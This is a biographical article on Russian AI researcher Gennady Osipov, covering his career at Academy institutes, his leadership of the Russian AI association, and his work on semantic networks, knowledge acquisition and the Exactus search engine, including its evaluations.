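# Gennady Osipov: career and main works of a Russian artificial intelligence researcher

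## Education, degrees and research posts

Gennady Semenovich Osipov (13 October 1948 – 7 July 2020) was a Russian computer scientist. He worked on artificial intelligence, mainly on programs that reason from stored knowledge, and later on text analysis and models of goal-directed behaviour. For more than 30 years he directed AI research at institutes of the Academy of Sciences, which ran most of the country's basic research for most of his career. He was also president of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence (RAAI) from 1996 until his death. Some English sources spell his patronymic "Simeonovich". He is not the sociologist Gennady Vasilievich Osipov, born in 1929, who was also a member of the Academy.

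*Искусственный интеллект и когнитивное моделирование* (Григорьев, Девяткин and colleagues, 2023), a scientific biography by eight of Osipov's colleagues and former students, is the fullest account of his career. They also published an English version, *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modeling* (2024), which spells Григорьев as Grigoriev. Because they knew Osipov well and admired him, they are more reliable about where he worked than about how much his work mattered. The other records are short, and two of them contradict the biography on dates.

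### Degrees, institutes and the AI of the time

Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, has two research degrees. The first, the candidate of sciences, is roughly equivalent to a PhD. The higher degree, the doctor of sciences, requires a second, larger dissertation, and many researchers never attempt it. The institute where Osipov spent the middle of his career had 33 candidates and 12 doctors on its staff in 2002.

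That figure comes from ROTOBO's *ロシアのＩＴ産業 その１* (2002), a survey of Russian computing research by a Japanese trade association. The survey describes an Academy institute as a state-owned organisation of full-time researchers, separate from the universities and answerable to the Academy. The Academy's computing division alone had more than 20 institutes. Some could also examine dissertations. The *Dissertation council* page of ISP RAS, the Academy's institute for system programming, describes a council that considers applications for both degrees. A researcher could therefore train, defend two dissertations and become a director without leaving the Academy. Osipov nearly did this, though he also taught at several universities.

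"Artificial intelligence" had a narrower meaning when Osipov entered the field than it has now. In the Soviet Union of the late 1970s and 1980s, it mostly meant work with knowledge bases, which are stores of facts and rules that programs use to draw conclusions. An expert system is a program that uses a knowledge base to solve problems in a specialist field. A medical expert system, for instance, might hold rules that link symptoms to diseases and apply them to a patient's symptoms. People wrote these rules themselves instead of training the program on millions of examples.

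The aim was to let people with no experience of hardware or software solve a problem from its data and a detailed description, according to *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov*, the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's profile of one of the founders of Soviet AI. But somebody still had to extract a specialist's knowledge and put it into the machine, and Osipov worked on this problem for much of his career.

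### Makhachkala, Moscow and the first degree

Osipov entered Rostov State University (now the Southern Federal University) in 1967 and graduated from its physics faculty in 1972. After a year of military service in the signal troops, he returned to his home city of Makhachkala and became a programmer at a newly opened computing centre. He soon became head of a department there, which eventually grew to 40 people. Григорьев and colleagues write that by the age of 30 he had experience of framing and solving important problems in the management of the national economy, but they do not name the problems.

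Osipov came to AI through postgraduate study in Moscow. According to his English staff page at the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (RAIRI), he was a postgraduate student at the Computing Centre of the USSR Academy of Sciences from 1979 to 1982. He defended his candidate's dissertation there in 1982. He seems to have kept his post in Makhachkala throughout, since he left the city only in 1984, according to the biography.

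His supervisor was Dmitry Pospelov, whom Tarasov (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, calls the father of AI in the USSR and Russia. The computer museum gives much the same credit to Germogen Pospelov, a different man, with whom Dmitry also published. Dmitry Pospelov founded situational control, a field concerned with running large systems, such as seaports, that nobody can describe with exact equations. The controller describes the present situation as objects and the relations between them, works out which known type of situation it belongs to, and takes the decision that suits that type.

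Pospelov also worked on applied semiotics, the use of signs and sign systems to represent and process knowledge. Averkin and Kobrinsky (2023), in *D.A. Pospelov and the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Soviet Union*, count his methods for building control systems on such sign-based models among his most important achievements. Osipov took up both subjects, and wrote a 1995 paper on semiotic modelling and situation control and a 1999 paper on applied semiotics with Pospelov. They therefore continued to work together for at least 17 years after the dissertation.

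### Pereslavl-Zalessky, 1984–2004

In 1984 the Program Systems Institute, a new Academy institute in Pereslavl-Zalessky, a small town north-east of Moscow, invited Osipov to head a laboratory. Soviet computing was expanding at the time. In 1983 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had issued decrees on developing computer technology, and the Academy's Institute of Informatics Problems was founded the same year. *To the 40th Anniversary of the Decrees of the Central Committee* (Zakharov, 2023) discusses these decrees.

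Osipov continued to work with Pospelov after the move. During the 1980s his group regularly took part in conferences sponsored by Comecon, the economic bloc of socialist states. He also worked at an international AI laboratory in Bratislava. Pospelov co-directed a laboratory of that name. Within a few years Osipov was the Program Systems Institute's deputy director for research.

Grigoriev and colleagues, who worked for him, credit his efforts with making the institute one of the country's leaders in AI by the end of the 1980s. The country's first national AI conference met in Pereslavl in 1988, which suggests that others in the field also took the institute seriously. ROTOBO's profile of the institute lists AI first among the fields in which it had achieved significant results, although the wording seems to be the institute's own.

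The RAIRI staff page gives a quite different chronology for these years:

| Post | Dates on the RAIRI staff page | Dates in the biography |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centre, Makhachkala | no entry | from about 1973 to 1984 |
| Program Systems Institute, Pereslavl-Zalessky | 1974–1984 | 1984–2004 |
| Institute for Systems Analysis, Moscow | 1984–2004 | from 2004 |

The staff page's dates are almost certainly wrong. Osipov could not have run a laboratory at the institute in Pereslavl in 1974, because the institute did not yet exist. ROTOBO gives 1984 as its founding date, and the preface to SORUCOM (2014), the proceedings of a conference on the history of Soviet computing, marks its thirtieth anniversary that year. According to the caption of *File:Pn-ips-1986-sign.jpg*, a photograph of the institute's sign, it began as a branch of the Academy's Institute of Problems of Cybernetics and took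 its own name only in August 1986.

The most likely explanation is a layout error. Moving each pair of dates down by one job would put 1984–2004 beside Pereslavl and 1974–1984 beside Makhachkala, which has no entry, and both would then match the biography. The page would still lack a line for Osipov's years at the Institute for Systems Analysis before 2015.

#### How the AI centre paid for its research

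At Osipov's initiative, the Program Systems Institute set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Center, the first AI centre in the country according to Григорьев and colleagues. It had to establish itself in the 1990s, when Russian science was short of money and many young researchers left the profession or emigrated.

Academy institutes in general responded by taking on applied work. According to the introduction to the ROTOBO survey, they did so because the state budget alone could neither maintain an institute nor keep its talented staff. A research group that takes on such contracts can easily end up only writing software for customers. The Pereslavl centre tried to use applied work to fund its other research. Its researchers quickly turned the results of basic research into working software, and the centre earned money from applied projects that used the software. It spent that income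 on exploratory research, whose results nobody could yet promise or sell.

The centre had general toolkits for building knowledge-based systems, including SIMER+MIR, and used them for more than 20 applied systems in the 1990s and 2000s, ranging from medical diagnosis to docking a spacecraft with an orbital station. It probably helped that the centre did not have to start from scratch for every customer. The biography gives no sums, so it is impossible to tell how much of the exploratory research the contracts paid for, or whether the centre ever turned down a research idea because no contract could fund it.

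In 2002, ROTOBO's list of the centre's current activities still included both practical projects and work much closer to basic research. The practical projects included systems for forecasting reserves of resources under quota. (Osipov's publications from 1999 include a paper on a system that predicted fish stocks and evaluated the allowable catch.) The more basic work included methods for simulating reasoning from arguments and precedents.

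Osipov received three successive individual grants for outstanding scholars by presidential decree, for 1997–1999, 1999–2001 and 2001–2003.

#### The doctorate

During the Pereslavl years, Osipov returned to the Computing Centre in Moscow to defend his second dissertation and became a doctor of physical and mathematical sciences. The dissertation's title translates as "Theory and technology of building knowledge bases through the interaction of knowledge acquisition methods". Knowledge acquisition means getting facts and rules into a knowledge base. They can come from a human specialist, from written texts or from data, and a method that suits one source may be useless for another. As the title indicates, the dissertation dealt with making several such methods work together.

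The year of Osipov's doctorate is uncertain. The biography by Григорьев and colleagues puts the defence in 1994, while Math-Net.Ru's *Osipov Gennadiy Semenovich*, an entry in a Russian database of mathematicians, dates the degree to 1993. A delay between the defence and the formal award cannot explain the difference, because the degree has the earlier date, so one of the years must be wrong. The defence was probably in 1994, because the biography also gives the place and title of the dissertation and comes from people who worked with Osipov, whereas the database gives only the year.

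The database also lists Osipov's two specialities, which are the theoretical foundations of informatics, and discrete mathematics and mathematical cybernetics. Both are closer to mathematics than to engineering, which is consistent with a doctorate in the physical and mathematical sciences rather than the technical sciences. In 1998 he received the title of professor, which in Russia is an academic rank, not a degree.

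### Moscow, 2004–2020

Osipov left Pereslavl after twenty years. In 2004 Yuri Popkov, a corresponding member of the Academy and director of its Institute for Systems Analysis in Moscow, invited him to become deputy director for research, the same rank he had held in Pereslavl. He built up a department of artificial intelligence and decision making there, with an attached centre for research and education. Some of his former students, who had joined him at the Program Systems Institute, also worked with him in Moscow.

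About ten years later the institute lost its independence during a wider reorganisation of Russian science. A 2013 federal law on the Academy moved its institutes from the Academy's direct management to a new state agency. Kazan Federal University's *1007 research centers under new managing structure* reports the resulting list, which covered almost all of the research centres and the organisations that serviced them. In December 2014, the Institute of Informatics Problems absorbed two other Moscow institutes, the Institute for Systems Analysis and the Dorodnicyn Computing Centre, and was renamed the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control" of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

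The Institute for Systems Analysis has been part of the Federal Research Center since 2015, according to HSE, a Moscow university that had set up a joint department with the institute in 2013. Math-Net.Ru's *Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control" of Russian Academy of Sciences* lists the institute among the center's other names. The merger put Osipov's department in the same organisation as the Dorodnicyn Computing Centre, where he had defended both of his dissertations.

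The RAIRI staff page lists him as deputy director of the Federal Research Center from 2015 to 2020. This agrees with all the other records, but the next two lines on the page do not. The merged center covered much more than AI, including control theory, information technology and applied mathematics, and in 2018 it set up a separate institute for its AI researchers. RAIRI's *About* page credits Osipov with the idea and names him as the first director.

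Despite its name, RAIRI is a research unit of the Federal Research Center, not a separate Academy institute like the one Osipov joined in 1984. It was based on the artificial intelligence and decision making department, and gave a new name and standing to a group he had already led for years. RAIRI continued after his death, and in November 2026 it was still publishing news of its work, including a digest of its clinical projects.

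## Leading the Russian AI association, teaching and public statements

Alongside his posts at the Academy, Osipov was president of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence (RAAI) for 24 years. The RAAI is a member of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), an umbrella body for national AI societies. EurAI's *Russian Artificial Intelligence Society (RAAI)* describes it as a public association for professionals in theoretical or applied AI research and development.

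### President of the RAAI, 1996–2020

The association elected Osipov to succeed his former supervisor, Dmitry Pospelov. Judging by the account of Григорьев and colleagues, its work under Osipov was mainly organising meetings and publishing.

The national AI conference began in Pereslavl in 1988, eight years before Osipov took over. The 15th took place in 2016, an average of one every two years. Osipov also presented his group's work there, and the 2016 proceedings include a paper he wrote with eight colleagues on a text-search system.

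Григорьев and colleagues write that he personally directed these conferences and the Pospelov Readings at the Polytechnic Museum in Moscow. The Readings could be named after either Dmitry or Germogen Pospelov, and the biography does not specify which. They continued after his death, running for two days in December 2022 under the title "Artificial intelligence: problems and prospects", and the Federal Research Center published the proceedings. A Moscow city seminar on AI also began under the association's auspices during his presidency.

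The association also ran summer schools. The fifth took place on 4–7 July 2019 in Dolgoprudny, near Moscow, where the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) has its main campus. According to the dblp computer science bibliography, Osipov edited the lectures for Springer with Aleksandr Panov and Konstantin Yakovlev. Both later helped to write his biography. ИСТИНА, a Russian database of research activity, has an undated notice for an AI school that had the RAAI's scientific support and was possibly part of the same series. The notice describes AI as a field that combines computer science, mathematics, cognitive science, linguistics and logic, and that had been through several rises and falls and was in another period of high expectations.

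The RAAI also published the proceedings of more specialised meetings, such as a 2019 workshop on driverless vehicles. The workshop proceedings list Pereslavl as the place of publication, 15 years after Osipov moved to Moscow, so the association evidently kept some connection with the town.

#### Two journals

For many years Osipov was editor-in-chief of *Artificial Intelligence News* (*Новости искусственного интеллекта*), which the RAAI published. In 2008 the Academy launched a second journal, *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*. He was its deputy editor-in-chief at first and its editor-in-chief in the last years of his life. He also sat on the editorial boards of *Proceedings of the Institute for Systems Analysis* and *Software Products and Systems*.

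These posts gave him a good deal of influence over what Russian AI researchers published, and his own group published in the same journals. The second issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making* carried a paper on text analysis by Osipov and two colleagues. Editors of specialist journals often publish in them, and there is no sign that he abused his position. Still, papers published there are weaker evidence of outside interest in his work than papers in a journal he had no connection with. The biography also appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making*, three years after his death.

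#### Who came after him

EurAI's undated directory entry *RAAI* lists Vadim Borisov as the association's president and Vadim Stefanuk as vice-president. Boris Kobrinsky chairs the 21-member scientific council, which includes Panov and Yakovlev.

The entry does not give the date Borisov took office, so somebody else could have served briefly between Osipov and him. However, it places Borisov at the Program Systems Institute, which is in Pereslavl, but gives him a postal address in Smolensk. This is a small clue that he followed Osipov directly, since the most natural explanation is that somebody typed Borisov's name and address over Osipov's old entry and forgot to change the institute.

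### The European fellowship

Григорьев and colleagues write that in the late 1990s Osipov became a "permanent member" of the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI, now EurAI) and worked in this post until his death. They add "ECCAI fellow" in English in brackets, so they probably mean a fellowship, which is an honour with no duties, rather than a seat on the committee.

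The confusion probably comes from the organisation's old name. ECCAI was a federation of national societies run by an elected board. The minutes of its 2002 general assembly (ECCAI, 2002) limit board members to three consecutive two-year terms, so nobody could have sat on the board permanently. The minutes list Osipov among 12 new fellows, but not among the seven members of the new board.

The minutes also show that Osipov became a fellow in 2002, not in the late 1990s. The fellowship programme started only in 1999, when the board chose the first 27 fellows, mainly former heads of ECCAI, former programme chairs of its conference and European fellows of the American AI association. Under the procedure for later rounds described in ECCAI (1999), national societies or their members nominated candidates, and six existing fellows and the ECCAI chair chose among them. New fellows received a certificate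 and an invitation to a fellows' breakfast.

The fellowship was still a considerable honour. EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program* limits the number of fellows to 3% of the total membership of its member societies. Candidates usually need at least ten years of work in AI after their doctorate. The other new fellows in 2002 included Georg Gottlob of the Vienna University of Technology and Boi Faltings of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology.

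It is less clear why Osipov received the fellowship, because the minutes cite "outstanding contributions over many years to the European AI community" for all 12 recipients together and give no individual reasons. Both scientific results and leadership of a member society count, and he had been running one for six years. The fellowship therefore shows that senior European colleagues thought well of him, but not how they judged any particular theory or method of his.

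In 1999 the RAAI was one of eight ECCAI member societies, out of 26, that sent nobody to the general assembly in Stockholm. According to ECCAI (2012), Osipov and Sergei Kuznetsov went to the 2012 assembly in Montpellier to present the RAAI's bid to host ECCAI's main conference in Moscow in 2016. Moscow came last in the first round with 8 votes, behind Trondheim with 11 and The Hague with 13. The Hague then won the run-off by 21 votes to 11.

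### Teaching

Osipov taught throughout the 1990s while working full-time at the institute in Pereslavl, and received the title of professor in 1998. He regularly lectured at the aviation technology academy in Rybinsk, later a university, and enjoyed going there. He also took an active part in founding a university in Pereslavl. In Moscow he taught at RUDN University, the Higher School of Economics (HSE) and Bauman Moscow State Technical University, as well as at MIPT. Григорьев and colleagues do not say when he taught at each.

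Former students from Rybinsk, Pereslavl, RUDN and MIPT went to work with him. They must have been especially useful in the 1990s, when an institute in a small town could not count on attracting experienced people. He also supervised postgraduates and was a member and deputy chair of dissertation councils at the Federal Research Center. His colleagues remember him speaking to students and full members of the Academy with equal respect.

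Григорьев and colleagues credit him with two textbooks but do not name them. They are probably the two books that Math-Net.Ru lists as his main publications:

- *Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (URSS, 2009), 272 pages
- *Methods of Artificial Intelligence* (Fizmatlit, 2011), 297 pages

Judging by its title, the first is clearly a teaching book. The second is less certain because Fizmatlit also published two of his research books, but HSE's publications catalogue lists it under education as well as mathematics and computer science, which makes it more likely to be a textbook. Neither catalogue describes the books' contents, and the titles suggest only that both were general introductions. In 2023 his colleagues wrote that students at several universities were still using his textbooks and course programmes.

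Osipov's last two teaching projects were at MIPT. In 2018 the institute set up a laboratory of cognitive dynamic systems on his initiative, whose name combines two of his research interests, systems that change over time and models of human thinking. In 2019 MIPT's school of applied mathematics and informatics opened an AI specialisation within its master's programme. According to the biography, MIPT's Center for Cognitive Modeling has its origins in organisations that Osipov created. The 2018 laboratory was probably one of them.

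### AI as an experimental science

Osipov set out his view of how AI research should work in "Artificial intelligence: the state of research and a view of the future" (title translated), published in *Artificial Intelligence News* in 2001 (no. 1, pp. 3–13). Григорьев and colleagues treat the article as a statement of his programme and quote its central passage, in which he calls AI an experimental science.

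This is not obvious. A physicist experiments on a world that already exists, whereas an AI researcher writes the program and then studies it. Osipov's answer was that the experiment lies in comparison, and he described a cycle:

1. The researcher builds a computer representation or model of some task.
2. The researcher compares its behaviour with that of other models, and with examples of a specialist solving the same problems.
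3. The researcher changes the model in the light of the differences, trying to bring the results closer together, and compares again.

Suppose the task is to diagnose a disease. A researcher might write two programs that represent symptoms in different ways, give both the records of patients already diagnosed by an experienced doctor, and look for cases where their answers differ from the doctor's, since each disagreement is a reason to revise something. With only one program, the researcher could not easily tell whether a few rules were faulty or the whole way of representing symptoms was.

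Osipov then added that the changes will improve the results "monotonically", meaning that each revision is at least as good as the one before, only if the researcher starts with reasonable representations and models. The diagnosis program shows why he might have thought so. If it records which symptoms a patient has but not the order in which they appeared, it cannot separate two diseases that differ only in that order. A rule that corrects the answer for one patient will then make it wrong for another, and the researcher can keep revising the rules indefinitely without improving the results overall.

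Osipov took his starting models largely from psychology and linguistics, an approach he called cognitive modelling. Григорьев and colleagues believe this approach worked. They attribute his group's progress in the 1980s and 1990s to AI specialists having changed their ideas about how human knowledge is organised and stopped relying on programmers' "naive theory of the psyche". They may well be right, but they do not describe a comparison between systems built with and without psychological models, which is the kind of evidence Osipov himself asked for.

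His account of the cycle suits expert systems well because a specialist's answers were the natural standard for checking them. It works less well once a program might be more accurate than the specialist, because a researcher who counts every disagreement as an error will never notice that the program was right. To notice this, the researcher needs another check, such as what later happened to the patient.

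The condition about starting models is more open to dispute. Programs that learn from large amounts of data can improve a lot even when their designers start without a detailed theory of how a specialist thinks. Osipov could have replied that designers still have to choose a representation, and that a bad choice will limit the program. This is true, but much weaker than the claim that the starting model should come from psychology.

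### The 2018 lecture and the national strategy

On 22 October 2018, Osipov gave a lecture called "Artificial intelligence and operations research" at the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow, as part of the ninth Moscow International Conference on Operations Research. Operations research uses mathematics to find the best decision, such as the cheapest way to supply a set of warehouses. Math-Net.Ru's video library lists the lecture without an abstract, so the title is the only indication of what he argued.

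He also spoke several times at scientific sessions of the Academy's general meeting, and its governing body included his results in annual reports on the Academy's achievements. At the Academy's request, he later helped prepare the draft of Russia's national AI strategy on its behalf. This was potentially his most important contribution to public policy, but the biography covers it in a single sentence, without saying which parts of the draft he worked on, what he argued for, or whether any of his proposals reached the final text.

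Osipov had close family in Israel and could have worked abroad, but he never planned to leave Russia, even in the 1990s. His colleagues report that he called himself a patriot "not in words but in deeds". No press interview with him has turned up, nor has any written statement of his views on AI risk or regulation.

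## Systems that take knowledge from experts and texts

Specialists often cannot explain how they do their work. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease within minutes but struggle to state the rules behind the diagnosis, because much of the skill has become habit. Usually a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist at length, tried to work out the rules and typed them in. Osipov wanted a program to do much of this work, so he needed a notation for knowledge that specialists could state only loosely. He later used the same notation for written text.

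### Heterogeneous semantic networks

A semantic network represents knowledge as objects joined by links. In the simplest kind, every link has the same meaning, such as "is a kind of". Osipov's heterogeneous semantic network joins the same objects by several types of link, so it can record that pneumonia is a kind of infection, affects the lungs, and causes fever. Mathematically, it is a set of objects with a family of binary relations (collections of ordered pairs), whereas the simple network has only one such relation.

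The types of link matter because they allow different conclusions. If pneumonia is a kind of infection and an infection is a kind of disease, a program can conclude that pneumonia is a disease. The same reasoning fails for "is next to", because a kitchen can be next to a hall and the hall next to a bedroom without the kitchen being next to the bedroom. If every link meant only "is connected with", the program could conclude almost nothing.

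Osipov set out the theory in a 1990 article, which appeared in English in 1992. He intended the networks for what Григорьев and colleagues call weakly structured fields, where specialists know a great deal but have no exact theory. The biography traces the idea to a test that psychiatrists and clinical psychologists have used since the late 19th century, in which a patient compares two concepts. Asked about a sparrow and a tree, one person might say that both are alive and another that sparrows sit in trees. Both answers connect the two, but through different types of relation. Jean Piaget, Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner studied such differences.

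His colleagues write that Osipov described considerably more types of relation than psychologists and psychiatrists use. A longer list allows finer distinctions in a network, but it also gives two experts more chances to label the same link differently. The biography mentions no test of how often experts disagreed.

Some researchers outside Osipov's old institute still use the networks. *Heterogeneous semantic networks in formal description of the organization of psychological structures* (Aleksandrov and Maksimova, 2024) uses one with nine types of logical relation to describe the psychological structure involved in playing a strategic game. Aleksandrov and Maksimova both work at the Academy's Institute of Psychology, although they published in the journal that Osipov used to edit.

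### Direct knowledge acquisition

Osipov took the form of the interview from the American psychologist George Kelly. Kelly thought that people understand the world through their own sets of contrasts, which he called constructs, and his repertory grid is a technique for bringing these out without suggesting the answers. It usually works like this:

1. The interviewer asks for several examples from the field, such as six lung diseases.
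2. The interviewer picks three of them and asks how two are alike and different from the third.
3. The answer supplies a contrast, such as "starts suddenly" against "starts gradually", and the expert places the other diseases on it.
4. The interviewer repeats this with new groups of three until no new contrasts appear.

The technique produces a table of examples and contrasts. It replaces a very hard question with many easy ones, because a doctor who cannot list the rules of diagnosis can usually say how two diseases differ from a third.

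According to Григорьев and colleagues, Osipov first used the grid to organise the conversation between an expert and a knowledge engineer. With direct knowledge acquisition, he had the program extract the knowledge itself. The biography does not list the program's questions, but the lung diseases illustrate how the answers could become a network. Each disease becomes an object, "sudden onset" becomes another, and a link of the type "has the symptom" joins them. If two diseases have exactly the same links, some knowledge is missing, and the program can ask the expert what tells them apart.

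His colleagues say that the method won international recognition. Osipov presented it in November 1990 at a specialist workshop on knowledge acquisition in Banff, Canada. John Boose at Boeing also built a program that interviewed experts, using repertory grids, in the mid-1980s. The biography gives no comparison with an ordinary knowledge engineer, so it is hard to say how much time Osipov's method saved or whether the resulting knowledge bases were better.

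#### SIMER+MIR

The toolkit SIMER+MIR implemented the theory in software. SIMER acquired knowledge directly, and the whole toolkit was meant to cover every stage of building a system, using knowledge from several kinds of source. A second toolkit, MIRACLE, was for systems that change over time. Osipov described SIMER+MIR in a 1990 article and published the underlying theory in a short 1997 monograph, *Acquisition of Knowledge by Intelligent Systems* (title translated). Besides the medical and spacecraft systems, the two toolkits were used for psychological diagnosis, environmental monitoring and the interpretation of telemetry.

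Fisheries show why such methods appealed to people outside computing. Osipov wrote the 1999 paper on fish stocks with Ludmila Sazonova and Maxim Godovnikov, according to dblp's *Gennady S. Osipov*. Nobody can count all the fish in a sea, so specialists have to estimate stocks from catch records, surveys and what they know of the species. A hypothetical rule might lower the forecast when surveys have found few young fish for two years running. Specialists could base such a rule on experience and use it even where nobody could write a reliable equation.

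#### Medicine

Osipov's main partner in medicine was G. I. Nazarenko, a full member of the Academy and his co-author for many years. They published a book on medical information systems and AI in 2003. According to Григорьев and colleagues, Osipov and Nazarenko were the first to regard diagnosis and treatment as a process that an information system could represent and manage.

According to the biography, they also introduced the concept of the clinical pathway, a planned sequence of tests, decisions and treatments for patients with a given condition. American hospitals were already using clinical pathways in the 1980s, so this can only be true of Russian work or of their particular formal model. Pathways suit software well because a program can compare what has happened to a patient with what should have happened by that stage.

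A standard pathway does not fit every patient. In 2010 Osipov, Nazarenko and two colleagues published a method for building treatment plans from precedents, meaning past cases. The general idea is to find earlier patients who resemble the new one and adapt the treatment they received. This partly avoids having to extract rules from doctors, since the hospital's records already contain their decisions. However, the program can repeat the doctors' mistakes unless it considers how the earlier patients fared.

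Григорьев and colleagues credit Osipov's work with making automated diagnosis more reliable and with giving reasons for its results. They give no error rates to support the first claim. The second is plausible for any system that reasons from explicit rules, because it can list the rules it used. Osipov continued to work on medical knowledge bases late in life, and a 2018 paper with four colleagues described one for planning preventive measures.

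### How a sentence becomes a network

In the early 2000s Osipov turned to text as another source of knowledge. In *Relational-situational method for text search and analysis and its applications*, Osipov, Smirnov and Tikhomirov (2008) combined heterogeneous semantic networks with the linguist Galina Zolotova's communicative grammar of Russian. Osipov's co-author Ivan Smirnov (2023) gives the fullest description of the method, now usually called relational-situational analysis, in *Интеллектуальный анализ текстов*.

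Zolotova held that the form of a sentence carries much of its meaning, though linguists have often studied the two separately. Her basic unit is the syntaxeme, a word or phrase defined by its general class (a person or a place, for example), its grammatical form and its function in the sentence. Smirnov compares a mother who takes her child "to school" with a proverb in which sins lead "to the abyss". In Russian both phrases have the same preposition and case, but "to school" gives a destination because a school is a place, whereas the abyss is a consequence.

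Osipov adapted this grammar for computers and distinguished more than 60 roles that a noun phrase can play. The program divides a text into clauses, works out the grammar of each clause and looks for its predicate, which is usually the verb. It then uses a dictionary of predicates for two steps:

- (predicate, preposition, case, class of noun) → role
- (role, role) → relation

The sentence *Мальчик идёт из деревни в лес* ("The boy is walking from the village to the forest") is an invented example, but its roles and relations follow the dictionary entry for "walk" that Smirnov reproduces.

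| Phrase | Class of noun | Preposition and case | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *мальчик* (the boy) | person | none, nominative | subject |
| *из деревни* (from the village) | place | *из*, genitive | starting point |
| *в лес* (to the forest) | place | *в*, accusative | destination |

The second step links each pair of phrases with a relation. The boy and the village get "moves from", the boy and the forest get "moves towards", and the village and the forest get "route". The result is a small heterogeneous semantic network with three objects and three types of relation. The same content in a different word order would produce the same network, which is useful because Russian word order is fairly free.

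#### The limits of a hand-built dictionary

All of this depends on the dictionary, which linguists had to write by hand. They read examples of each predicate, mainly in articles from the newspaper *Izvestia*, and recorded which phrases could go with it. After more than ten years they had covered about 3,500 verbs and verbal nouns, enough for over 90% of the predicates in those articles. The dictionary could easily lack many more of the predicates used in other kinds of writing, such as medical records.

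Smirnov reports a test on about 1,500 sentences in which annotators had marked some 3,300 phrases with their roles. Without human help on syntax or noun classes, the dictionary program gave the right role to 58.7% of the phrases. Its reported precision was 86.9%, but this overstates its true precision because Smirnov counted only phrases that the annotators had also given a role. Roles that the program gave to other phrases did not count as errors.

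Even with perfect syntax and noun classes, the program found only 71.6% of the roles. Smirnov mainly blames gaps in the dictionary and rigid matching, which requires a phrase to fit an entry exactly. Automatic syntax alone lowered the figure to 68.5%, and automatic noun classes alone lowered it to 61.4%. The program assigned noun classes from word lists and word endings, and this rather crude step seems to have done more damage than the parsing.

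Osipov's group used machine learning quite early to fill some of the gaps. For clauses with no known predicate, they used a program to derive over a thousand rules from examples in Zolotova's dictionary of syntax. On new data, these rules found 58% of the correct answers (recall), with a precision of 83%.

Later, his former students trained a program to find the syntax and the roles together. They had too little hand-marked text, so they used the dictionary program to label about 48,000 sentences and trained the new program on those. On the original test, its combined score for precision and recall (F1) was 71.0%, against 70.1% for the dictionary program. After they enlarged the test set and cleaned up the training data, it reached 75.5%. The new program could handle predicates that were missing from the dictionary, but it had also been trained on the dictionary program's mistakes.

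Embeddings helped more with unknown predicates. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A program can then treat an unfamiliar verb like the familiar verbs it resembles.

Smirnov also compares rules with a neural network on the narrower task of finding emotional verbs in YouTube comments and identifying who felt the emotion and what caused it. The neural network was right 77.4% of the time and the rules 50.1%. The rules used a smaller dictionary made for this task, so the result does not measure Osipov's original program, but it is strong evidence that writing dictionary entries by hand was no longer the best approach. Smirnov's remaining argument for explicit roles and relations is that people can inspect them, which matters to psychologists who want to know which features of a text led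 to a conclusion.

Psychologists later used the method too. *The Method of Relational-Situational Analysis of Text in Psychological Research*, by Smirnoff, Osipov and colleagues, describes a tool for analysing written text that researchers built under Osipov's guidance to improve psychological diagnosis.

### Exactus and its evaluations

The best-known application was Exactus, a search engine that Osipov's group created in 2008. It passes a query to other search engines, such as Yandex and Google, and sorts their results again by comparing the network for the query with the networks for the titles and extracts they return. The score is a weighted sum:

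relevance = *a* × words + *b* × phrases + *c* × roles + *d* × relations, where *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1

The first two terms measure how many words and phrases the query and the document share. The third counts shared words that play the same role in both, and the fourth counts matching relations.

Smirnov's example is the question "What does hypertension lead to?" One document states that hypertension leads to a poor blood supply to the tissues, and another that chronic lack of sleep leads to hypertension. Both contain "hypertension" and "leads to", so a search by words alone cannot distinguish between them. Hypertension is the cause in the question and the first document but the result in the second, so the first document gets the higher score.

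#### First place in 2008?

Exactus is said to have come first in both precision and recall in a 2008 Russian search competition. The competition was ROMIP, a seminar where research groups and companies tested their methods on the same data. *Российский семинар по оценке методов информационного поиска (РОМИП) в 2004 году* (Агеев, Губин and colleagues, 2005) shows that the organisers came from universities and from firms including Yandex and Rambler. The data for 2004 included 730,000 web pages from Yandex's Narod.ru and 60,000 Russian legal documents.

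Osipov's group took part from 2007 to 2010. Participants received several million documents and tens of thousands of queries, and had to run the searches automatically. Independent assessors then judged the documents the systems found. This tested the group's ranking method on a fixed collection, not the public website that re-sorted results from Yandex and Google.

Smirnov plots the 2008 results as graphs of precision at eleven levels of recall and concludes that Exactus did better than the other participants, both when one assessor's approval was enough to count a document as relevant and when all of them had to agree. The claim of first place is therefore probably true for the search task he describes, though he was on the winning team and gives no numerical scores.

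It is much less clear that Osipov's networks were the reason. Only about 37% of the queries that the assessors judged contained phrases with roles, and only 16% of those, or about 6% of all the judged queries, contained a predicate. The great majority of queries therefore had no predicate to look up in the dictionary of predicates. Smirnov accepts that no single factor explains the result and credits the combination of machine learning, statistics and semantic analysis. A paper by Smirnov and Ilya Tikhomirov in the RusVectores catalogue, on integrating linguistic and statistical search in Exactus, also describes a mixed system.

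#### A clearer test on questions

A later experiment better isolates the effect of roles and relations. Two annotators wrote 195 questions in Russian and put them to Yandex, Google, Bing and Yahoo. They took the first 20 results from each, marked which ones answered the question, and compared several ways of sorting the combined list. The table shows how often a correct answer came first.

| Method of sorting | Correct answer in first place |
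|---|---|
| Random order | 26.0% |
| Shared words only | 46.1% |
| Words, roles and relations, using the dictionary | 53.9% |
| Words, roles and relations, using the trained program | 58.0% |

Roles and relations therefore added about 8 percentage points with the dictionary and 12 with the trained program. This is a real improvement on direct questions, where one would expect roles to help most. The experiment shows that Osipov's approach was better than counting shared words, but it did not include the original rankings of any of the four search engines, so it leaves open whether the approach was better than Google.

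#### Science, plagiarism and patents

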